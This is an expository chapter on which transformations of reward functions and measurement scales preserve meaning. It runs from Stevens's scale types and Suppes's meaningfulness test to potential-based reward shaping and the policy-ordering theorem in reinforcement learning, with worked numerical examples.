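# What Stays the Same When Rewards and Learned Representations Are Transformed

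## Permissible transformations and what they leave unchanged

In reinforcement learning, an agent (a program that takes actions) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward function is the rule that gives a number to each step the agent takes. Many different reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour. Similarly, a neural network computes a long list of internal numbers for any input, called its representation of that input, and many different lists can lead to the same output. Anyone who wants to use these numbers to work out which outcomes a reward function favours, or how a network organises what it has learned, has to separate what all the equivalent versions share from what is only a choice of description. This problem first arose in measuring temperatures, lengths and sensations, and much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

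### Temperature and the four kinds of scale

A pot of water at 60 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit, the same pots are at 140 and 86 degrees, and 140 is only about 1.63 times 86. The ratio changes because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* explains, the zero of the Celsius scale is arbitrary and doesn't correspond to an absence of temperature.

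Ratios of temperature differences stay the same when we switch between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Suppose we add a third pot at 20 °C (68 °F). The step from the second-coolest pot to the hottest is three times the step from the coolest to the second-coolest in both Celsius (30 degrees against 10) and Fahrenheit (54 against 18). To convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, we multiply by 9/5 and add 32. The 32 cancels when we subtract one temperature from another, and the 9/5 cancels when we divide one difference by another. The same cancellation works for any rescaling $x' = ax + b$ with $a > 0$.

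The psychophysicist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, built a general classification on this kind of observation. A British committee had spent seven years on whether anyone can measure human sensation, and its members had ended up about as far apart as they began. Stevens thought that they were really disagreeing about the word "measurement". His proposal was to sort scales by the changes that leave the scale's form intact:

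| Scale | Example | Changes allowed | What every allowed version shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Numbers on football players | Any one-to-one relabelling | Which things count as the same |
| Ordinal | Hardness of minerals | Any increasing function | The above, and the order |
| Interval | Celsius, Fahrenheit | $x' = ax + b$, with $a > 0$ | The above, and ratios of differences |
| Ratio | Length, mass, absolute temperature | $x' = ax$, with $a > 0$ | The above, and ratios of values |

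Hand (1996) notes in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement* that statisticians now call these changes admissible or permissible transformations. The more changes a scale permits, the less its numbers convey. A nominal scale permits nearly any change, and its numbers convey only whether things are the same or different. At the other extreme, what Stevens later called an absolute scale, such as a count of eggs, permits only the transformation that leaves the numbers unchanged.

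Stevens wanted the classification mainly as a guide to which statistics to use. If three items score 1, 4 and 7, the middle item is at both the median and the mean. Squaring the scores gives 1, 16 and 49, which preserves their order. The middle item is still the median, but the mean is now 22, which no item scores. So on an ordinal scale, whether an item is at the mean depends on which of the equally good sets of numbers is used, but whether it is the median does not.

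The type of a scale can also change as knowledge grows. Temperature was ordinal when people could say only that one body felt warmer than another. Gas thermometers made it an interval scale. Thermodynamics then added an absolute zero, so only the size of the degree was still a matter of convention.

### Which statements are meaningful

The philosopher Patrick Suppes turned the idea into a test for individual statements. In Suppes (1959), in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*, a statement that uses numerical quantities is empirically meaningful only if its truth value stays the same under every appropriate transformation of those quantities. "The mass of the sun is greater than $10^6$" fails, because it is true in some units and false in others. "The mass of the sun is at least ten times that of the earth" passes. (Roberts, in a passage quoted in *Ordinal vs. Ratio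 Revisited Again*, credits this definition to Suppes and to a later paper by Suppes and Zinnes, and finds it already inherent in Stevens's treatment.)

The test catches subtler mistakes than a missing unit. Suppes imagines a psychologist whose new ability test gives scores that only rank children. The psychologist conjectures that whenever one child has a lower score divided by age than another, that child also has a lower I.Q. Suppose the first child is 7 years old with a score of 3, and the second is 12 with a score of 7. Their ratios are 3/7 (about 0.43) and 7/12 (about 0.58), so if the first child has the higher I.Q., the conjecture is false. But because only the order of the scores matters, the psychologist could just as well have recorded the 3 as a 6 and left the 7 alone. The first child's ratio would then be 6/7 (about 0.86), and the same two children would fit the conjecture, even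 though nobody had learned anything new about them.

A statement can pass the test for meaningfulness without being informative, even if its parts are meaningless. "This stone has mass 4", with no unit, fails the test, and so does its denial. But joining the two with "or" gives a statement that is true in every unit, so it passes. This problem led Suppes to explore a logic with a third value, "meaningless", alongside true and false. Such statements are rare in this subject, so the simple test is enough.

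Suppes, paraphrasing the mathematician Hermann Weyl's point about the motions of bodies, writes that only the masses of bodies relative to one another have an objective meaning. In the same sense, the objective content of a reward or a representation is whatever all the permissible transformations leave unchanged.

### The scale type of preferences

Preferences also have a scale type, which depends on what the person is choosing between. Suppose someone prefers the sea to the mountains and the mountains to staying at home. If we know only this ranking, utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 describe it as well as 1, 0.1 and 0 do, so utility is ordinal. If this person is then offered a choice between the mountains for certain and a coin toss between the sea and home, the coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 under both sets of utilities. Someone with the first set takes the mountains and someone with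 the second tosses the coin, so choices between gambles can distinguish utility functions that produce the same ranking.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out how far this goes. Call any set of outcomes with stated probabilities a lottery, and assume four things about a person's preferences:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
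- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into both options, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference.

Then there is a utility function $u$ such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The preferences determine $u$ up to a positive affine transformation, so any other function whose expected value ranks the lotteries the same way has the form $au + b$ with $a > 0$.

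The uniqueness half takes only a few lines. Pick the best and the worst outcomes, and assume that the person isn't indifferent between them. For any outcome A, continuity gives a probability $p$ at which the person doesn't care whether they get A for certain or a lottery that pays the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise. Any utility function that fits the preferences must therefore satisfy

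$$u(A) = p\,u(\text{best}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{worst}) = u(\text{worst}) + p\,\big(u(\text{best}) - u(\text{worst})\big).$$

The person's choices alone determine $p$. We can freely choose the utility of the worst outcome and the gap between worst and best, which set the scale's zero and unit. So utility is an interval scale, like Celsius. "The sea has twice the utility of the mountains" is meaningless, but "going from home to the mountains raises utility nine times as much as going from the mountains to the sea" is a meaningful claim about which gambles the person would take. Since each person's utility has its own zero and unit, the theorem gives no way to add or compare the utilities of two people.

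### Rewards that arrive over time

A reward function differs from a utility function in that it scores single steps, and the agent cares about the total. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, write it as $(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \tau, \mu_0, R, \gamma)$:

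- $\mathcal{S}$ and $\mathcal{A}$ are finite sets of states and actions.
- $\tau(s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu_0$ gives the probability of each starting state.
- $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and landing in state $s'$.
- $\gamma$, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value.

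A trajectory is a whole history $\xi = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$, and its return is the discounted total $G(\xi) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The Q-function $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return to expect when the agent first takes action $a$, whatever $\pi$ recommends, and follows $\pi$ from then on. Each can be computed from the other:

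$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V_\pi(S')\big], \qquad V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_\pi(s,A)\big],$$

where the first average is over next states and the second is over the actions of $\pi$. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return from the starting states. There can be several of them, but they all share a single optimal Q-function.

For example, suppose a machine has one state and two buttons. At every step the agent presses left, for a reward of 3, or right, for a reward of 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the policy "always left" has value $3 + 0.9 \times 3 + 0.81 \times 3 + \ldots = 30$. Under the same policy, the Q-value of the right button is the return from pressing right once and then left forever, which is $1 + 0.9 \times 30 = 28$.

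In the terms of the previous subsection, a policy is a lottery over trajectories and the return is the utility of a trajectory. Doubling every reward doubles every return. If every trajectory is infinite and $\gamma$ is 0.9, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to every return. Neither change affects the ranking of policies. But rewards apply to individual steps rather than whole trajectories, which allows changes that have no counterpart in utility theory. Potential shaping, for example, adds a term to each step's reward that depends on the states at the start and end of the step.

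### When two rewards count as equivalent

Stevens and Suppes started from the permissible transformations and asked what they leave unchanged. For rewards, it is easier to work in the other direction, starting from what should stay unchanged. Let $f$ be any rule that computes something from a reward function, such as the set of optimal policies or the return of every trajectory. Two rewards are equivalent for $f$ when $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$. This divides all possible reward functions into non-overlapping classes, and Skalse and colleagues call the division the invariance partition of $f$.

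With two buttons, a reward function is a pair of numbers $(x, y)$, the rewards for left and right. The set of all reward functions is therefore a plane, and we can draw the partitions on it.

- Let $f$ be "which button is best?" There are three classes: the half of the plane where $x > y$, the half where $x < y$, and the diagonal line between them, where the buttons tie.
- Let $f$ be "by how much does left beat right?" Now each class is a line parallel to the diagonal. The pairs (3, 1) and (5, 3) are equivalent, and (30, 10) is not equivalent to either, although it belongs with both of them under the first question.
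- Let $f$ be "what is the return of every trajectory?" Each pair is now alone in its class, because the returns of "always left" and "always right" give away $x$ and $y$.

One definition covers two rather different situations. In the first, somebody is trying to learn an unknown reward function $R^*$ from data, and $f$ describes what the data contain. Even with unlimited data, the learner could settle on any reward in the same class as $R^*$; in the usual phrase, the reward is identifiable only up to that class. In the second, somebody wants to use the reward to compute something, and $f$ describes the thing they want. Then any reward in the same class as $R^*$ is good enough. (Comparing the two partitions shows whether the data suffice for the use, and it also gives a way to rank sources of data by how ambiguous they are.)

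The definition is not specific to rewards. If we replace the reward function with a network's representation and let $f$ be the network's output, the same construction sorts representations into classes.

### Groups and orbits

A list of equivalent rewards would be endless, so we can instead describe a class by the transformations that turn one member into another. A natural way to do this is with a group, a set of transformations that contains the identity (which changes nothing), every composition of its members, and an inverse for each member. For example, the transformations that add the same constant to both buttons' rewards, $(x, y) \mapsto (x + c, y + c)$, form a group. Adding zero is the identity, adding $c$ and then $d$ is the same as adding $c + d$, and subtracting $c$ undoes adding it.

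A group action is a rule for how each member of a group moves the points of a space, where applying two members in turn has the same effect as applying their composition. The same group can have several actions. For example, the numbers under addition can shift both buttons, as above, or only the left one. The orbit of a point is the set of points the group can reach from it. When the group shifts both buttons together, the orbits are the lines parallel to the diagonal, which are the classes for "by how much does left beat right?" If multiplication by a positive number is also allowed, the orbits become the diagonal and the half-planes on either side of it, which are the classes for "which button is best?"

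Two orbits of a group action are either identical or disjoint, so being in the same orbit is an equivalence relation. Conversely, every equivalence relation comes from some group in this way, so finding such a group is not a discovery. For any equivalence relation on a set, the bijections (one-to-one maps of the set onto itself) that send every point to an equivalent point form a group. If two points are equivalent, the map that swaps them and leaves every other point alone is in this group, so each orbit is a whole equivalence class.

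That group is useless in practice, because knowing that the swap is allowed requires already knowing that the two points are equivalent. To be useful, a set of transformations must generate the classes and also be simple and the same for every starting point.

If the machine has a third button, shifting all the rewards or scaling them by a positive number still leaves the best button unchanged, but these transformations no longer connect all rewards that share a best button. The rewards (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) both make the first button best, yet no shift and scaling turns one into the other, because the second button is two thirds of the way from worst to best in one case and one third in the other. Lowering the second button's reward by 1 does turn (3, 2, 0) into (3, 1, 0), but whether that change is permissible depends on the starting rewards. Applied to (1, 3, 2.5), it gives (1, 2, 2.5),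 which changes the best button from the second to the third.

Skalse and colleagues say that $f$ determines $R$ up to a set of transformations $T$ when two rewards give the same $f$ if and only if some member of $T$ maps the first to the second. $T$ doesn't have to be a group. The "if" direction requires every transformation in $T$ to leave $f$ unchanged, and it is often the easy one to prove. The "only if" direction requires $T$ to be complete, so that any two rewards with the same $f$ are related by one of its members. Without it, we know that some differences between rewards don't affect $f$, but we can't yet say that all the others do.

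### Who picks the use

A good objection to calling any of this "objective" is that what counts as permissible depends on $f$, and somebody has to choose $f$. Rewards have no content if $f$ returns the same answer for all of them, while every decimal place is content if $f$ returns the reward itself. In the two-button machine, the size of the gap between the buttons' rewards is a fact about the reward for some questions and an accident of notation for others, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one question over another.

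The choice was there in measurement theory from the start. Stevens himself asked how we can transform a scale's values and "still have it serve all the functions previously fulfilled", which presupposes that somebody has decided what the scale is for. Even the temperature example isn't free of it. Different thermometer fluids expand at different and nonlinearly related rates, so they disagree about which intervals of temperature are equal. According to the physicist Ernst Mach, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, there is no fact of the matter about which fluid expands most uniformly until people choose a standard one. (Realists about measurement disagree, and hold that measurable properties exist independently of such conventions.)

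Statisticians have argued for decades about how this applies in practice. Critics of Stevens pointed out that a statistical procedure relies on assumptions about how numbers are distributed, and that anyone can run it on numbers from any source. Stevens partly conceded, admitting that means computed on ordinal scales often lead to fruitful results. Hand argues that the detailed wording of the research question determines which invariances the data need. He doesn't go as far as some authors, who let the question define the scale type of the data, because he thinks this complicates matters for no gain.

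The best reply to the objection is to accept that equivalence is relative to a use, and to state the use. The claim that two rewards are equivalent is incomplete until it specifies in what respect, for example that they have the same optimal policies in a particular environment. The completed claim is true or false regardless of who makes it or what they hoped for. Once the use is explicit, one can also prove which transformations don't affect it, or check whether a reward learned for one purpose will serve another.

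When we measure mass with a balance and a pile of weights, the permissible transformations seem so obvious that hardly anyone notices a choice. Rewards have no such default, because the same function might be used to train one agent, to predict another, or to explain what a person wants, and these uses permit different changes. A claim about the objective content of a reward is therefore only as well justified as the choice of the use it names, and invariance alone can't justify that choice.

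## Reward changes that preserve the best policy

Reward functions are most often used to find a best policy, and many changes to the rewards do not change which policy is best. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and an agent starts in state A with two actions. "Direct" ends the episode with a reward of 5. "Detour" gives a reward of 0 and leads to state B, where the only action ends the episode with a reward of 6. The return is 5 for Direct and $0 + 0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$ for Detour, so Detour is best.

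### Scaling and constant shifts

The simplest safe change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number, $R'(s,a,s') = c\,R(s,a,s')$ with $c > 0$. Doubling the rewards in the example gives returns of 10 and 10.8, and the detour still wins. (Multiplying by zero would make every policy optimal, and multiplying by a negative number would make the worst policy the best.)

Scaling the rewards is guaranteed to preserve the best policy only if the agent maximises its return and nothing else. Many algorithms also give the agent a fixed bonus for acting randomly, which matters less as the rewards get larger. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) therefore limits its claim about scaling to the unregularised setting, where there is no such bonus.

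Adding a constant to every reward does not change the best policy when all trajectories are infinite, but it can when some end sooner than others. If we subtract 1 from all three rewards in the example, the direct route is worth 4 and the detour is worth $-1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 3.5$. The best action changes because the subtraction lowers two rewards on the detour but only one on the direct route. A bonus for every step has the opposite effect. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines rewards written by language models, warns that such bonuses can favour longer trajectories or delay the end of an episode. Even a milestone bonus that the agent can collect only once can change which trajectory is better.

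### Potential shaping

People who design rewards often want to add hints, because an agent rewarded only at the goal has little to learn from until it gets there. But hints can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot can stand far from a goal or near it, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 3. The designer adds a reward of 1 for every step towards the goal, with no penalty for steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking straight to the goal from the far position gives a return of $1 + 0.9 \times (3 + 1) = 4.6$. Stepping back and forth forever gives $1 + 0.81 + 0.81^2 + \ldots \approx 5.26$, so the best policy now never reaches the goal.

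Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that don't come from a potential. A potential function $\Phi$ assigns a number to each state, and potential shaping changes the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

If the robot's far position has potential 0 and its near position has potential 10, a step from far to near adds 9 to the reward and a step back subtracts 10. A round trip from the far position adds $9 - 0.9 \times 10 = 0$, so the robot can no longer gain extra reward by pacing back and forth.

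In the A–B example, let the potential be 0 at A, 10 at B and 0 at the end:

| Step | Original reward | Shaping term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to end ("direct") | 5 | $0.9 \times 0 - 0 = 0$ | 5 |
| A to B ("detour") | 0 | $0.9 \times 10 - 0 = 9$ | 9 |
| B to end | 6 | $0.9 \times 0 - 10 = -10$ | −4 |

The detour's return is $9 + 0.9 \times (-4) = 5.4$, exactly as before. Yet anyone who read the new rewards one step at a time would conclude that reaching B is good and leaving it is bad, and from the original rewards they would conclude the opposite. Both conclusions are mistaken, because how the return is split between the steps is a choice of description and doesn't show what the reward favours.

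### Why shaping works

The proof is a telescoping sum. After $n$ steps, the discounted shaping terms add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \big(\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. With finitely many states, $\Phi$ can't grow without limit, so $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The shaped return of an infinite trajectory is therefore

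$$G'(\xi) = G(\xi) - \Phi(s_0).$$

All trajectories that start in the same state lose the same amount, whichever actions the agent takes and wherever they lead. Averages over those trajectories therefore drop by that amount too, so $V'_\pi(s) = V_\pi(s) - \Phi(s)$ and $Q'_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ for every policy. All the Q-values in a state shift by the same amount, so the gaps between actions stay the same and so do the best actions. In the example, the value of B drops from 6 to −4 while the value of A stays at 5.4.

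Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also prove the converse. Suppose two rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ give returns that differ, for all trajectories from a given state $s$, by an amount $\Phi(s) = G_1 - G_2$ that depends only on $s$. Take a step from $s$ to $s'$, followed by any trajectory $\xi'$, and call the whole thing $\xi$. The reward for the step is the return of $\xi$ minus the discounted return of $\xi'$, so

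$$R_2(s,a,s') = G_2(\xi) - \gamma G_2(\xi') = \big(G_1(\xi) - \Phi(s)\big) - \gamma\big(G_1(\xi') - \Phi(s')\big) = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

So potential shaping is exactly the set of changes that shift returns by an amount fixed by the starting state.

Adding a constant is a special case. A potential of −10 in every state gives a shaping term of $0.9 \times (-10) + 10 = 1$ on every step. Every step of a cycle can therefore carry a positive shaping reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, contrary to the common claim that an agent can't earn any shaping reward by going round a cycle. Looping still gives the agent no advantage, because the shaping rewards add up to the same total under every policy.

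Episodes that end need one more condition, and the standard choice is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero. Otherwise, when the sum stops after $n$ steps, the term $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ is left over, and it can depend on when and where the episode ended. Suppose the end state has a potential of 10 and both A and B have a potential of 0. The leftover term is 9 for the direct route and 8.1 for the detour, which makes their returns 14 and 13.5 and reverses the choice. Subtracting 1 from every reward went wrong earlier because a constant shift needs the same nonzero potential in every state, including terminal ones.

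Within these limits, the potential can be anything. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses this freedom to take potentials from a model that works with images and text, even though the model may misjudge how close a state is to the goal. A poor potential may slow learning, but it can't change which policies are best.

The potential can also change over time. If the shaping term is $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t)$, the same cancellation leaves only $-\Phi(s_0, 0)$, provided the potentials stay bounded. Letting the potential depend on the action can change which policy is best, because the sum then leaves $-\Phi(s_0, a_0)$, which isn't the same for every first action. For example, if "detour" has potential 1 at A and everything else has potential 0, the detour's shaped return is 4.4 and the direct route looks better. *Action-Dependent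 Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the agent has to remove the effect of such potentials from its learned Q-values before using those values to choose an action. Here, adding 1 back to the detour's Q-value restores the right choice.

### Whether any other addition is safe

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also contains a result in the other direction: potential shaping is necessary, in the sense that any other addition to the reward may make a suboptimal policy look best unless we assume something more about the environment. (Positive scaling is allowed as well, but it isn't an addition.)

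Every addition that isn't potential shaping does harm in some environment with some original reward, but not necessarily in the environment at hand. Suppose we add 0.3 to the reward for "direct" and leave the other two rewards alone. This isn't potential shaping. If the potential is zero at the end, leaving B's reward unchanged requires a potential of zero at B, and leaving the reward for "detour" unchanged then requires a potential of zero at A, so potential shaping would also leave the reward for "direct" unchanged. The direct route is now worth 5.3, still less than the detour's 5.4, so the best action is the same. If the original reward for "direct" had been 5.2, the same addition would have raised it to 5.5 and reversed the choice.

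So a designer who knows the rewards and the dynamics can safely add a wider range of reward terms than one who has to choose before knowing them, who is limited to potential shaping.

Even when the dynamics are unknown, knowing the reward can allow changes beyond potential shaping and scaling that still preserve the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate give an example with two states. The first reward is 1 when the agent takes a certain action in state 1 and stays there, 0.5 when that action takes it to state 2, and 0 otherwise. The second reward swaps the 1 and the 0.5. Under either reward, a policy's expected return is a positive multiple of the expected discounted number of times it takes this action in state 1, so the two rewards rank all policies the same way whatever the dynamics are. But no combination of potential shaping and scaling turns one reward into the other.

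The swap preserves the best policy only because there are no other rewards. Suppose a second action in state 1 always gives a reward of 0.7, and both actions always leave the agent in place. The original action gives 1 and is best. After the same change to the rewards, it gives 0.5 and is worse than the second action. An added term that must preserve the best policy for every possible reward function can't rely on such coincidences.

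### Moving reward between next states

When an action has several possible outcomes, we can also move reward between them. Suppose an agent buys a ticket that wins half the time. It makes no difference to the expected reward whether winning pays 10 and losing pays 0, both pay 5, or winning pays 100 and losing costs 90. Skalse and colleagues call changes of this kind $S'$-redistribution, and we can call them successor redistribution. Two rewards differ by successor redistribution when, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

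$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_1(s,a,S')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S')\big].$$

The rewards for transitions that never happen can take any value at all, because they have no weight in the average.

Successor redistribution leaves every Q-value exactly where it was. The equation for the Q-function contains the reward only through its expected value for each state and action, and has only one solution. We can also run the equation backwards. If we know the Q-function of a policy, then

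$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S')\big] = Q_\pi(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_\pi(S')\big],$$

so the Q-function determines every expected reward. As Skalse and colleagues conclude, it determines the reward function up to successor redistribution and no further.

Unlike potential shaping, successor redistribution depends on the probabilities of the next states. If the ticket won only 10% of the time, the three ways of paying for it would have expected rewards of 1, 5 and −71. Successor redistribution also requires a reward function that can depend on the next state, not only on the current state and action.

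### Every change that keeps the best policy

Potential shaping, scaling and successor redistribution don't account for everything that leaves the best policy alone. To describe the rest, Skalse and colleagues define a wider class. The reward $R_2$ is an optimality-preserving transformation of $R_1$ if there is a function $\Psi$ from states to numbers such that, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}_{S' \sim \tau(s,a)}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s),$$

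with equality exactly when $a$ is an optimal action in $s$ under $R_1$.

This definition gives a way to construct rewards that preserve the optimal actions. We choose any number $\Psi(s)$ for each state. For each action that was already optimal, we set the reward so that the immediate reward plus the discounted $\Psi$ of the next state equals $\Psi(s)$ on average. Every other action can have any reward that makes this average smaller than $\Psi(s)$.

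In the version of the A–B example where "direct" has a reward of 5.3, we can set $\Psi$ to 5.4 at A, 6 at B and 0 at the end. "Detour" gives $0 + 0.9 \times 6 = 5.4$, which equals $\Psi(A)$, and "direct" gives only 5.3. If "direct" had a reward of 5.6, no $\Psi$ would work. $\Psi$ must be 0 at the end and 6 at B, so the equality for "detour" forces $\Psi(A) = 5.4$, but "direct" would give 5.6, which is larger than $\Psi(A)$.

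Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards have the same set of optimal policies if and only if one is an optimality-preserving transformation of the other. Here an optimal policy must choose an optimal action in every state, including states it never visits. Suppose that $R_2$ satisfies the definition. Then the largest value of the left-hand side in each state is $\Psi(s)$. This equation defines the optimal value function of $R_2$ and has only one solution, so $\Psi$ is that function. The actions that reach equality are therefore the optimal actions for $R_2$, and by assumption they are also the optimal actions for $R_1$. Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimal actions, the definition holds with $\Psi$ as the optimal value function of $R_2$.

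The class is very large. For example, if we set $\Psi$ to zero everywhere, we can assign a reward of 0 to every optimal action and −1 to every other action. This reward has the same optimal policies as the original, but we can only learn from it which action is best in each state, not how much better it is or what outcome the agent is after.

### Applying a change twice

In the A–B example, adding 0.3 to "direct" once keeps the best action. Adding it again raises the direct route to 5.6, above the alternative's 5.4, and reverses the choice, so a shift that is permissible for one reward may not be permissible for the reward it produces.

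This can't happen with potential shaping. Shaping with $\Phi_1$ and then with $\Phi_2$ is the same as shaping once with $\Phi_1 + \Phi_2$. A potential of zero changes nothing, and shaping with $-\Phi$ undoes shaping with $\Phi$. Potential shaping therefore forms a group, and each of its members is a fixed list of numbers that we can add to any reward function. For fixed dynamics, the same is true of successor redistribution, whose members are the lists with an expected value of zero for every state and action. We can also combine these shifts with positive scaling in either order if we rescale the shift, because shaping with $\Phi$ and then multiplying by $c$ gives the same result as multiplying by $c$ and then shaping with $c\,\Phi$.

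Skalse and Abate state that optimality-preserving transformations form a group too. This doesn't contradict the example, because they use the word "transformation" for a map that may treat each reward function differently. "Add 0.3 to 'direct' if the detour stays best, and otherwise do nothing" is such a map, and applying it repeatedly never changes the best action. Their claim also has to require that the maps are one-to-one and reach every reward function. Otherwise even their set of positive scalings includes the map that rescales every nonzero reward to size 1, which has no inverse. With this requirement the claim is true, but every equivalence relation comes from some group in the same way. The shaping shifts are more useful, since we can list them without knowing which policies are optimal.

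### The best policy, the ordering and the returns

Saying that a reward change "doesn't matter" might mean that it preserves the set of optimal policies, the ordering of all policies by expected return, or the exact returns. These requirements are listed from weakest to strongest.

| Change | Optimal policies | Ordering of all policies | Expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive scaling by $c$ | Same | Same | $c$ times as large |
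| Potential shaping | Same | Same | All shift by one amount |
| Successor redistribution | Same | Same | Same |
| Other optimality-preserving changes | Same | May differ | May differ |

A reward change can preserve the best policy without preserving the ordering of all policies. Suppose the agent has a third action at A, "quit", which ends the episode with a reward of 2. Quitting, going direct and taking the detour are then worth 2, 5 and 5.4. A policy that takes the detour 95% of the time and quits otherwise has an expected return of $0.95 \times 5.4 + 0.05 \times 2 = 5.23$, which is better than going direct. If we add 0.3 to the reward for "direct", going direct is worth 5.3 and beats this policy, although always taking the detour is still best. An answer key can even reverse the order of two actions. If it gives a reward of 0 for "detour", −0.5 for "quit" and −1 for "direct", quitting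 looks better than going direct.

The ordering of policies matters whenever the agent might not find the best one. Skalse and colleagues observe that practical algorithms are often not guaranteed to find it, and suggest that preserving the whole ordering may be prudent.

Preserving exact returns is a stricter requirement still, and it differs depending on whether it applies to the expected return of each policy or the return of each trajectory. By the shaping formula, potential shaping lowers a policy's expected return by the average potential of the starting states. If the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, and their potentials are 3 and −3, the expected return of every policy stays the same, but the return of every trajectory changes. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards give every policy the same expected return exactly when they differ by successor redistribution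 and by potential shaping with an average potential of zero over the starting states.

Potential shaping preserves the return of every possible trajectory from the starting states only if the potential is zero at each of those states. Successor redistribution is not allowed in general when these returns must be preserved, because a winning ticket that pays 100 gives a different return from one that pays 10. The only other change allowed is to rewards on transitions the agent can never reach.

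### Which changes preserve the whole ordering

Skalse and Abate also proved the policy-ordering theorem. It applies when there are finitely many states and actions, the agent can reach every state, and the discount is strictly between 0 and 1. For fixed dynamics and discount, two rewards then rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by a combination of potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive scaling.

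The "if" half follows from what each change does to expected returns. The "only if" half uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of rewards,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a,s'} \eta_\pi(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s'),$$

where $\eta_\pi(s,a,s')$ is the expected number of times that the agent makes the transition, with later times discounted. For the detour, the weights are 1 on the step from A to B and 0.9 on the step from B to the end.

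For any mixture of two policies' weights, some policy has exactly those weights. The argument for utilities therefore also works here, with the best and worst policies in place of the best and worst outcomes. If two rewards rank all policies in the same order, their expected returns satisfy $J_2 = a J_1 + b$ with $a > 0$. (If all policies tie under one reward, they tie under the other, and any positive $a$ works.) Scaling $R_1$ by $a$ and shaping it with a potential of $-b$ at the starting states gives every policy the same expected return as it has under $R_2$.

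The remaining claim, that rewards with equal expected returns differ only by successor redistribution and potential shaping, follows from counting dimensions. With 10 states and 4 actions, a reward function is a list of $10 \times 4 \times 10 = 400$ numbers. Knowing the expected return of every policy fixes 31 independent combinations of these numbers, which leaves 369 independent directions in which the reward can change. Successor redistribution accounts for $10 \times 4 \times 9 = 360$ of them, and potential shaping with an average of zero over the starting states accounts for 9 more. Only the zero change belongs to both kinds, so together they span all 369 directions.

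In the original A–B example, without the option to quit, adding 0.3 to "direct" preserves the whole ordering of policies, because there is only one choice to make and a policy is better the more often it takes the detour. By the theorem, the change must then be a combination of the three kinds, even though it isn't potential shaping alone. Dividing the original rewards by 4 gives 1.25, 0 and 1.5, and shaping these with potentials of −4.05 at A, −4.5 at B and 0 at the end gives 5.3, 0 and 6, which are the rewards after adding 0.3. Adding 0.6 instead would require multiplying by a negative number. Once the agent can also quit, even adding 0.3 is no longer a combination of the three kinds.

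All rewards with the same ordering therefore have the same ratios of differences between the expected returns of policies, just as all versions of a utility function have the same ratios of differences in utility. With "quit" available, switching from quitting to going direct achieves $3/3.4$, or about 88%, of the improvement from switching from quitting to the detour. Adding 0.3 to "direct" raises this to 97%, while shaping, scaling and redistribution leave it at 88%.

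The theorem is about rankings of policies, and policies can't produce every lottery over trajectories. In the ticket example, no policy can guarantee a win. If we also compare how rewards rank these impossible lotteries, a reward of 10 for a win and a reward of 100 can give different rankings, so successor redistribution no longer always preserves the ranking. Skalse and Abate show that two rewards agree on all lotteries over trajectories from the same state, including those the environment doesn't allow, exactly when they differ by potential shaping and positive scaling.

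## What demonstrations and comparisons reveal about a reward

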